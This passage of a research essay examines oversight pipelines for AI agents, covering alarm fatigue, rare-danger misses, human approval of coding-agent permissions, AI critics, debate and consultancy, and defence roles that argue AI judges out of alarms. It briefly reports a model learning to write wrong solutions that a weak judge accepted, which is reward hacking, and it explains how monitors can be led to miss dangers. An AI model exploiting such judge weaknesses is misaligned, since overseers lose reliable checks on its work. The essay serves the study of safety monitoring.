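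In these experiments, false alarms led people to ignore alarms they could check, but mainly when they were also busy. The experiments were short, at about 13 minutes per block of 100 decisions, and the students earned money for accuracy. Someone who has reviewed false alarms for months may become less willing to check.

The students also checked more when the alarm missed more faults. In the second experiment, when 2% of the containers that raised no alarm were faulty, they checked almost none of them. When 7% were faulty, they checked about 40%. With the third task, the same increase in misses led them to check only about 9%. So people can partly make up for a filter's misses by looking at cases that raised no alarm, but only if they know about the misses and have the time.

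### Rare dangers

People also miss dangers simply because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having people search visual displays for a target among other items. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

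The effect comes mostly from a change of threshold, and people can still tell targets from non-targets almost as well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people need more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

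Habit can add to the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who answer "nothing there" many times in a row may give the same answer before they have finished looking. In some experiments, people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. A reviewer who clicks "approve" all day could easily develop the same habit.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. Fourteen radiologists divided the cases among themselves. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

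The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

Signal detection theory separates changes in how much evidence radiologists require from changes in how well they distinguish cases with cancer from those without. The threshold *k* was about −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists required more evidence when cancer was rare. Discrimination (*d*′) was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory, but 50 cancers are too few to establish that difference.

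The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it, so prevalence wasn't the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them more careful in the clinic. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

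The strength of the effect seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells. In these experiments, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect no target. In a mammogram task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the effect and made them too ready to report cancer.

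Reviewers of alarms often get lopsided feedback. Users are likely to complain when a false alarm stops their work, but a danger that a reviewer dismissed may never be discovered. This could push reviewers towards dismissing alarms even if nobody has asked them to.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried to keep people from missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also caused more false alarms.

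### One dangerous command among many prompts

The most direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests for permission. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with the text of a clearly dangerous command.

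The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so a person reviewing everything it let through would have raised the total to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

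The fall from 17% to 5% looks like alarm fatigue. If showing testers fewer requests had kept the rate at 17%, they would have blocked more dangerous requests in total, even if a filter had first discarded up to about 70% of the dangerous ones. But the testers were already missing 83% early in the session, before they had seen many requests. They may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs.

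Tiredness, distrust or the rarity of dangerous commands could each have caused the decline in the study, because testers had worked longer and seen more harmless requests by the time they reached later ones. People who approve quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. The testers had nothing they valued at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. People might protect their own code more carefully, or they might be even more careless when nobody is watching.

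The comparison is also between people alone and a classifier alone. To test a filter, Anthropic would have had to show some testers all the requests and others only those the filter kept, then compare how many dangerous commands each group blocked.

Records of ordinary use are consistent with inattention but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers from this that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most individual commands are probably safe and deserve approval.

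Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want fewer interruptions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking permission. Sixty-two per cent had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Like the students who ignored nearly every alarm, these users had stopped judging each request.

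### Public warnings about disasters

Evidence from public warnings is divided on whether the cry-wolf effect occurs outside the laboratory. Mackie's *Warning fatigue* (2014), a thesis on Australian bushfires, notes that emergency managers and the public assume the effect is real, while some disaster researchers consider it a myth. The limited research on sudden disasters had found that warning fatigue did not change how people perceived risk. Mackie suggests that the effect may depend on the type of disaster, how often warnings come and how far in advance. But according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance.

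The research on sudden disasters gives some reason to doubt that false alarms generally make people ignore real ones, but it is weaker evidence about review queues. Most people receive disaster warnings only occasionally, their own lives may be at stake, and they can check a warning by looking at the sky or turning on the news. A reviewer may face hundreds of alarms a day about someone else's files, which is more like working in the busy chemical plant.

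### Which causes a filter would relieve

A filter reduces workload more directly than it addresses the other causes. In the example with 100,000 actions, it cuts the queue to about a ninth of its length, although a higher threshold could do the same. A shorter queue will help less if reviewers are busy mostly with other work, as the students with a third task were.

Reviewers' distrust of alarms should decrease as precision rises, but perhaps slowly. Before the main trials, the students in Manzey and colleagues' study had practised with the alarm system and knew its exact precision. Reviewers who have spent a year with a bad monitor, by contrast, may keep ignoring its alarms after a filter has raised its precision, at least until someone shows them the new precision figures.

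A filter only partly solves the problem that real dangers are rare. For a reviewer who sees only alarms, the prevalence of real dangers equals the precision of the alarms. The filter in the example raises it from 0.9% to 7.9%, but Caruso and colleagues count anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence.

Particular kinds of danger would also remain much rarer than that. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

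A kind of danger that accounts for one in 60 real alarms would make up only about 0.13% of the filtered queue. The miss hypothesis predicts that the filter also tends to dismiss dangerous cases that have a plausible innocent explanation. If it does, those cases will be even rarer in the queue, and reviewers will be more likely to overlook the few that reach them.

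## Experiments on critics, debaters and assigned dissent

A defence role suppresses fewer real alarms when the judge is better at telling good excuses from bad ones. Researchers have mostly studied that ability outside safety review, by giving a human or AI judge an argument from someone who was assigned a side.

### Critics that look for faults

An AI critic lists what is wrong with a piece of work, and a dismissal role does the same for an alarm. A critic that invents a bug in a program wastes a programmer's time, but if a dismissal role invents a flaw in a real alarm and the judge believes it, nobody acts on the danger.

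*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained an early critic, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, which was easier because they knew which bugs the critiques should have found. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

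CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than they did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by having CriticGPT draft many critiques and choosing among them with a formula that gave a bonus for each passage criticised. Like lowering a monitor's threshold, raising the bonus increases both the number of bugs caught and the number invented. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

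Adding a person gave better results than any setting of the bonus. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments, and the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer made-up problems. The contractors were in effect dismissing alarms, and they lost few real ones. But they could run the code and take their time, which a reviewer with hundreds of alarms a day can't do.

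Critics released since then show the same trade-off. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on proposed code changes, the rate of invented comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for a Llama model, and models that found more problems tended to invent more. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that two configurations of the programming agent Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known problems, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. A more selective reviewer, which discards comments that the code contradicts, found only 12% to 20% of the problems, but 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Some unmatched comments may be correct, because a list of known problems is rarely complete.

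Better tools can improve both precision and recall. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), AI agents search apps for planted defects. Anthropic's Opus model filed 383 reports when it ran in a simple program and 237 when it ran in Claude Code, but it found more of the defects in Claude Code. Asking a critic to look again seems less useful. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second pass over the same work had a precision of 21.0%, compared with 26.2% for a single pass. If the same is true of dismissal roles, asking for more reasons to dismiss an alarm would tend to produce worse reasons.

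OpenAI has chosen to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms in its automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer, which checks AI-written code for bugs and security holes. According to ZenML's summary, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI favoured precision to keep developers' trust, and its own developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This suggests that developers still take the comments seriously, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer did not report.

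Precision that is high in a test can also fall sharply in use, where faults may be rarer. *Delulu* (2026) asks AI judges to spot code that refers to things that don't exist. The better judges had a precision of at least 93%, and their main weakness was missing faults, but half the samples were faulty. A judge with 93.4% precision and a 90% catch rate on this test would wrongly flag about 6% of sound code. If only 2% of code were faulty, its precision would fall to about 22%.

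Reviewers can also mistake a fault for a strength. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of files that instruct coding agents on a project. Two of the AI reviewers, OpenCode and Claude, caught only 3.9% and 3.2% of the flaws that people caught. In one case, a file referred to a folder that did not exist, and OpenCode praised the folder structure. If a reviewer assigned to argue against raising alarms made this mistake, it would present evidence of danger to the judge as reassuring.

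### One adviser or two opponents

Debate and consultancy are two ways for a judge to learn from an AI model that knows more than the judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can usually ask questions.

Consultancy is the closest match to a dismissal role that nobody opposes. The dismissal role argues for the right answer when an alarm is false and the wrong answer when it is real. But experimenters usually assign consultants the wrong answer half the time, whereas most alarms in a real queue may be false. If so, a judge who accepted every dismissal would usually be right but would miss every real danger. The judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong is therefore a better guide to missed dangers than average accuracy.

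In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the advisers could read the story, but a tool checked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancy. An AI judge that believed every consultant would have scored 50%, so the consultants' arguments helped the AI judges very little.

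Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by selecting their most convincing arguments. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The models were already good at arguing for right answers, so the selection mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. A company that used a more persuasive model in its dismissal role could therefore miss more real problems, unless the judge also improved or someone argued the other side.

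A weak adviser may do little harm. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing a single human consultant. With AI advisers, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing a single consultant, at least partly because the models argued unconvincingly for wrong answers.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and images. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But when the judges could see everything the advisers could, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

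Some researchers object that consultancy is too easy to beat, because it forces the adviser to defend answers it would never have chosen. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of question. The judges found the consultant as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat less likely to accept a right one. In a review pipeline, an advocate for the alarm would probably have a similar effect, saving real alarms but also keeping some false ones.

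The newest comparison is less favourable to AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people and AI models about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read the arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

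Among the AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with a consultant and from 85% to 79% with a debate, though the second fall was not statistically significant. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Adding an opponent therefore does not guarantee that an AI judge will be more accurate than it would be without hearing any arguments.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
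|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | People | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 79% |

### Evidence the judge can check

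The quotation tool in Khan and colleagues' experiment prevented advisers from passing off invented quotations as genuine, but it could not make them mention evidence that hurt their case. When human judges erred in consultancy, it was most often because they had failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that an adviser can also mislead by how they frame true evidence. An opponent helps because it has a reason to supply what the other side left out.

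Letting the judge see the source may work even better. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, AI judges who read the article were more accurate than those who relied on advisers, even when the judge was a weak model. A judge who can read an agent's log should therefore do so rather than rely on the defence's account of it. When a log is too long for the judge to read, narrowing the dispute may help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two sides reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For the branch deletion, one such point might be whether anyone but the user had worked on the branch.

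The judge also has to do the checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had an AI model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and argue for its answer. The same model then played a critic that agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They tested five such pairings of stronger and weaker models.

In three pairings, the judge was more accurate with the critic than when it heard only the solver. It accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge became less careful. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only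 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic had said.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. On the programming problems, a second adviser who defended its own answer helped less than a critic.

In the successful pairings, the judge became about as accurate as the critic. A role that argues against raising alarms might help less, because Elasky and colleagues' critic was neutral and free to agree.

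Training can make an advocate harder to judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its solutions, rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge. When they trained it only to solve problems, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

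In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic began writing longer arguments and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for detailed arguments. A monitor that explains its alarm and a dismissal role that attacks the explanation closely resemble the solver and the critic. If a company rewarded the dismissal role whenever the judge dropped an alarm, the judge could end up dropping nearly all of them, even though the monitor had made its case first.

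### Judges who abandon a correct verdict

A judge should change its verdict when given a good argument, but some AI judges do so too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight AI models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers with another model's reasoning for a different answer. The models' first answers were right about half the time.

After reading the full opposing argument, the models abandoned a correct answer 45% of the time and a wrong one 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini gave up 21% of its correct answers, while Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80%. The models responded to the quality of the reasoning, since the arguments that persuaded them were better on average, but they also responded to style. Depending on the form of the challenge, they abandoned between 16% and 76% of their correct answers, and the most effective form gave no reasons.

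These rates would make a poor filter. Suppose a judge had upheld every alarm in the example with 100,000 actions, then reversed its decisions at the average rates for a full argument. It would keep 52 of the 95 real alarms and 3,357 of the 9,990 false ones. Raising the monitor's threshold instead, until the same number of false alarms remained, would keep about 86 real ones.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because Kim and Khashabi used multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed, and newer models may abandon correct answers less often. Models in the study abandoned correct answers 45% of the time on average when the opposing argument came as a reply in conversation, but 31% of the time when they saw their own answer and the opposing one side by side and had to choose. A pipeline could therefore show the judge the alarm and the defence together, before the judge gives a verdict.

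*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) distinguishes judges that reverse whatever they have just said from judges that an argument can steer towards a chosen answer. In an ordinary test, a judge that reverses too readily makes mistakes in both directions. But in a pipeline where a defence role challenges only the alarms the judge has upheld, every reversal dismisses an alarm. A designer can check whether a judge reverses too readily by also having someone challenge its dismissals. If the judge reverses those just as often, it is reacting to the challenge rather than the evidence.

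Judges on a panel can also sway one another. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. A judge that alone gave the right answer abandoned it in 26% of discussions, while a judge that alone gave a wrong answer abandoned it in 18%. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of people who had read a debate but had not discussed it with one another, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. A pipeline with several judges could likewise count their votes before they see one another's reasons.

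### Devil's advocates

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured view whatever they believe. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that this led to better decisions than following unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar benefits from dialectical inquiry, in which the challenger also proposes an alternative.

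This somewhat supports challenging alarms, since a monitor's alarm is also a recommendation that people might follow too readily. But the experiments mostly measured the quality of business decisions and forecasts, and did not measure how often the advocate persuaded a group to dismiss a correct warning.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate. This was true whether or not they knew the advocate's real opinion, and even when that opinion matched the role. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, which may explain the difference. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*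 (2018), Nemeth suggests that people like devil's advocacy because they want the benefits of dissent without the conflict.

A human judge who knows that the defence has to argue for dismissal may discount its arguments. If the judge first thought the alarm was real, discounting them would lead the judge to dismiss fewer real alarms, but also fewer false ones. Hiding the assignment would probably make the defence more persuasive, whether the alarm was real or false.

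Telling the judge that the defence was assigned to disagree is fairer, because the judge can then ignore the disagreement itself and consider only the defence's reasons. But this isn't a complete remedy. The students in Brenner and colleagues' experiment knew they had read only one side's arguments, and those arguments still swayed them.

A dismissal role counts as dissent only if the judge is inclined to believe the alarm. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that even a mistaken challenger frees other people to disagree. Reviewers who have learned to distrust alarms already lean towards dismissal, so someone arguing for dismissal agrees with them, and they need a dissenter who argues that the alarm is real.

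## Experiments that add a defence role to AI judges

The consultancy experiments mostly scored judges on how often they picked the right answer, so they show little about how a defence role trades misses against false alarms. Some newer systems add a defence role alongside an AI judge that decides whether a person is guilty, code is unsafe or a post is hateful. The most informative tests run the same judge with and without the defence and count both kinds of error.

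### A lawyer for the accused

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) studied AI models that predict verdicts in criminal cases. The facts in a court judgment mostly follow the prosecution's account, and models that read them tend to convict. Jeong and Lee tried to correct this by adding a lawyer agent that presents arguments to the judge model.

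In the main experiment one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, acts as both judge and defence lawyer. It first extracts who did what to whom, and with what intention. It then considers three questions in order: whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and whether the accused was responsible for it. At each step the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer argues against guilt, and the judge answers again. The judge is told to accept only defence points that fit the facts, and the lawyer may reply "No Objection". If the defence succeeds at any step, the case ends in an acquittal, so the lawyer has up to three chances to free a guilty person.

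In one South Korean case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant. The defendant held him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police came, and the man died. The AI judge first found this force excessive. It reversed its finding after the AI lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. These facts were already in the file, but the judge had passed over them until the lawyer raised them.

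The main test used Chinese criminal cases from the CAIL collection. Other researchers had made the innocent cases by rewriting the facts of real cases. If a guilty verdict counts as an alarm, a false guilty verdict is a false alarm and a false acquittal is a miss. Jeong and Lee report the two error rates below. *d*′ and *k* are calculated from those rates using signal detection theory.

| | Without the lawyer | With the lawyer |
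|---|---|---|
| False guilty verdicts | 53.21% | 10.71% |
| False acquittals | 3.93% | 33.93% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Threshold (*k*) | −0.92 | +0.41 |

Adding the lawyer made the judge's threshold for convicting much higher but barely changed how well it distinguished guilty people from innocent ones (*d*′). If the judge had kept its original *d*′ and only raised its threshold until it convicted the same 10.71% of innocent people, it would have convicted about 67% of the guilty. With the lawyer, it convicted 66%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 280 guilty and 280 innocent cases, and a test that small could miss a change in *d*′ of up to about 0.4 in either direction.

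The judge's accuracy still rose, from 71% to 78%, because its original threshold was badly placed for a test in which half the defendants were innocent. A designer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the lawyer had made the judge better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones.

In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions with 200 dangerous ones, these rates would cut false alarms from about 5,215 to 1,050 and dangers caught from 192 to 132. The lawyer would remove about 70 false alarms for each real alarm it removed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed danger does, and here the courtroom is a poor model for safety review. Jeong and Lee deliberately accept more false acquittals because a false conviction is irreversible and a false acquittal can be corrected. In a review pipeline, the reverse is often true. Someone can release an action that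 the monitor wrongly blocked, but may not be able to recover files that an agent deleted.

### Real acquittals and other models

Jeong and Lee repeated the comparison with two other small models and two other sets of cases. One set, ELAM, also includes rewritten innocent cases. The other contains 3,412 real South Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals. In the table, each arrow runs from the result without the lawyer to the result with it, and *d*′ is again calculated from the published error rates.

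| Cases | Judge | False guilty verdicts | False acquittals | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | Qwen | 53.2% → 10.7% | 3.9% → 33.9% | 1.68 → 1.66 |
| CAIL | Llama | 60.4% → 40.4% | 2.5% → 18.6% | 1.70 → 1.14 |
| CAIL | Gemma | 57.5% → 26.4% | 1.1% → 9.3% | 2.11 → 1.95 |
| ELAM | Qwen | 56.4% → 23.2% | 5.6% → 21.6% | 1.43 → 1.52 |
| ELAM | Llama | 64.0% → 41.6% | 0.4% → 22.0% | 2.29 → 0.98 |
| ELAM | Gemma | 66.0% → 36.6% | 0.0% → 2.0% | not calculable → 2.40 |
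| Real | Qwen | 84.5% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 31.3% | 0.27 → 1.45 |
| Real | Llama | 36.7% → 46.4% | 45.1% → 19.1% | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Real | Gemma | 90.2% → 29.9% | 1.2% → 36.1% | 0.98 → 0.88 |

On the rewritten cases, the lawyer never clearly improved the judges' ability to tell the guilty from the innocent, and it made Llama's much worse. Results were better on the real cases. Qwen alone hardly distinguished between the two groups, convicting 90% of the guilty and 84% of the innocent. With the lawyer, it convicted 69% of the guilty and 17% of the innocent, an improvement that changing its conviction threshold could not have achieved. Llama also improved, although for some reason it convicted more people with the lawyer than without. Gemma did not improve.

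The large gain with Qwen suggests that a defence can help a judge that would otherwise repeat the accusation. Jeong and Lee checked whether the lawyer was merely matching phrases such as "self-defence", which appear in its instructions and which they had also used to find many of the real acquittals. The lawyer worked about as well on acquittals at the first step, most of which rested on a lack of proof.

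This gain may not require a permanent defender, however. In Debate-Feedback, one of the rival systems, copies of the model with identical instructions discuss the case. On the real cases with Qwen, Debate-Feedback convicted 43% of the innocent but acquitted only 5% of the guilty, a *d*′ of 1.79, higher than the lawyer's. On CAIL its *d*′ was 1.37, lower than the lawyer's.

All three judges are small models from 2024. When Jeong and Lee tried the lawyer on GPT-4.1 mini, false guilty verdicts fell from 40% to 21% on CAIL, but only from 59.7% to 58.5% on the real cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they fell from 77% to 62% on the real cases. That comparison doesn't include false acquittal rates, so it can't show whether the judges became better at telling guilty from innocent or just less willing to convict.

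Jeong and Lee also examined the 404 guilty people whom Qwen acquitted in the real cases. Of these acquittals, 370 came at the first step, and in about 68% of those the judge reasoned that the crime was established but then ruled that it was not. A better model would probably make this mistake less often. In the 171 assault cases, the judge typically gave too much weight to a claim of self-defence in a fight that both sides had joined. In fraud cases, it accepted an unsupported denial of intent. These errors are more worrying for safety review than the contradictory rulings because they occur in dangerous cases with a plausible innocent explanation, where the miss hypothesis predicts that a dismissal role will do harm.

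### Changing the lawyer and the court

Jeong and Lee removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, with Qwen as the judge, to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | CAIL: false guilty | CAIL: false acquittals | ELAM: false guilty | ELAM: false acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.7% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| No lawyer | 27.9% | 37.1% | 38.8% | 2.0% |
| Neutral critic instead of lawyer | 55.7% | 5.7% | 56.4% | 2.0% |
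| No extraction of facts | 13.2% | 42.1% | 8.0% | 62.4% |
| No three-step structure | 31.1% | 72.1% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 9.3% | 27.1% | 47.6% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned model with lawyer | 0.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The version without a lawyer has different error rates from the judge in the main comparison, probably because the full system also keeps the three legal questions apart. Adding the lawyer to this version raised *d*′ from 0.92 to 1.66 on CAIL but lowered it from 2.34 to 1.52 on ELAM, so the nearly constant *d*′ in the main comparison is not a general rule. Whether the lawyer improves or worsens discrimination depends on the cases and on what the judge does without it. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer".

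The neutral critic had the same opportunity to make the judge reconsider, but the judge still convicted more than half of the innocent defendants. A second opinion alone was therefore not enough to move the threshold, which shifted because of the lawyer's assigned side.

The judge also needed some structure to resist the lawyer's arguments. It acquitted 62% of guilty defendants in ELAM when it didn't have the extracted facts. In CAIL, without the three steps, it convicted 28% of guilty defendants and 31% of innocent ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

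The most extreme result came from a model that other researchers had trained on rewritten innocent cases. It had already learned to look for innocence, and when Jeong and Lee added the lawyer, it acquitted almost everyone. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding a dismissal role to a monitor it had trained to avoid false alarms. Even if the role worked well with one version of the monitor, it might stop the next version from raising alarms, so the company would need to retest the two together after each update.

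A lawyer with gentler instructions seems to have done better. On CAIL it reduced false guilty verdicts from 53% to 31%, and the published scores imply that it raised false acquittals only to about 7%. That gives a *d*′ of about 2.0, compared with 1.68 for the judge alone in the main comparison. On the real cases, however, the judge convicted 59% of innocent defendants even with the gentler lawyer. Changing the wording of the lawyer's instructions is in effect a way to set the judge's threshold for conviction, but an awkward one, because its effect varies so much between kinds of case.

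### A defence for suspicious code

Searching programs for security holes is closer to the work of a safety monitor. In *Let the Trial Begin*, Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025) built a mock court for this called VulTrial. A "security researcher" lists possible vulnerabilities in a piece of code, and a "code author" either disputes each claim or concedes it and proposes a repair. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board flags the code only if it finds at least one claim valid, severe and in need of immediate repair. GPT-4o plays all four roles.

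The test used 435 pairs of functions from real software. The two functions in each pair are at least 80% identical, but only one is vulnerable. Widyasari and colleagues then removed the code author role and kept everything else. They report results for pairs, and the rates below are calculated from those results.

| | Without the code author | With the code author |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 78.2% | 57.5% |
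| False-alarm rate | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| *d*′ | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The defence removed a quarter of the real alarms and just over a third of the false ones. The board was close to guessing in both versions, and the small rise in *d*′ is within the margin of error. Widyasari and colleagues instead emphasise the share of pairs in which the board judged both functions correctly, which rose from 14.5% to 22.1%. But a board that flags most functions will usually flag both members of a pair, so a higher threshold for flagging can raise this score even if the board is hardly better at telling them apart.

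The code author was also trained on 50 pairs. GPT-4o wrote the training answers; it was told which functions were vulnerable and instructed not to deny real flaws completely. The trained code author still disputed four claims for every one it conceded, whereas the original had conceded two for every one it disputed. The system's catch rate fell from 59.8% to 20.9% and its false-alarm rate from 52.6% to 15.9%. Its *d*′ was 0.18 before the training and 0.19 after it, so the training raised the threshold for flagging code without making the system better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones.

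Longer debates, by contrast, lowered the threshold for raising an alarm. With three rounds instead of one, the catch rate rose from 57.5% to 63.2% and the false-alarm rate from 47.1% to 56.1%, because the code author conceded more claims as the debate went on. A designer who changes the number of rounds may therefore change the threshold unintentionally.

The moderator seems to matter too, but the evidence is doubtful. Without a moderator, the catch rate reportedly dropped to 16%. The four scores published for that version are identical to those for a quite different version, in which training had altered three of the roles, so one set may be a copying error.

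### Defending adverts during training

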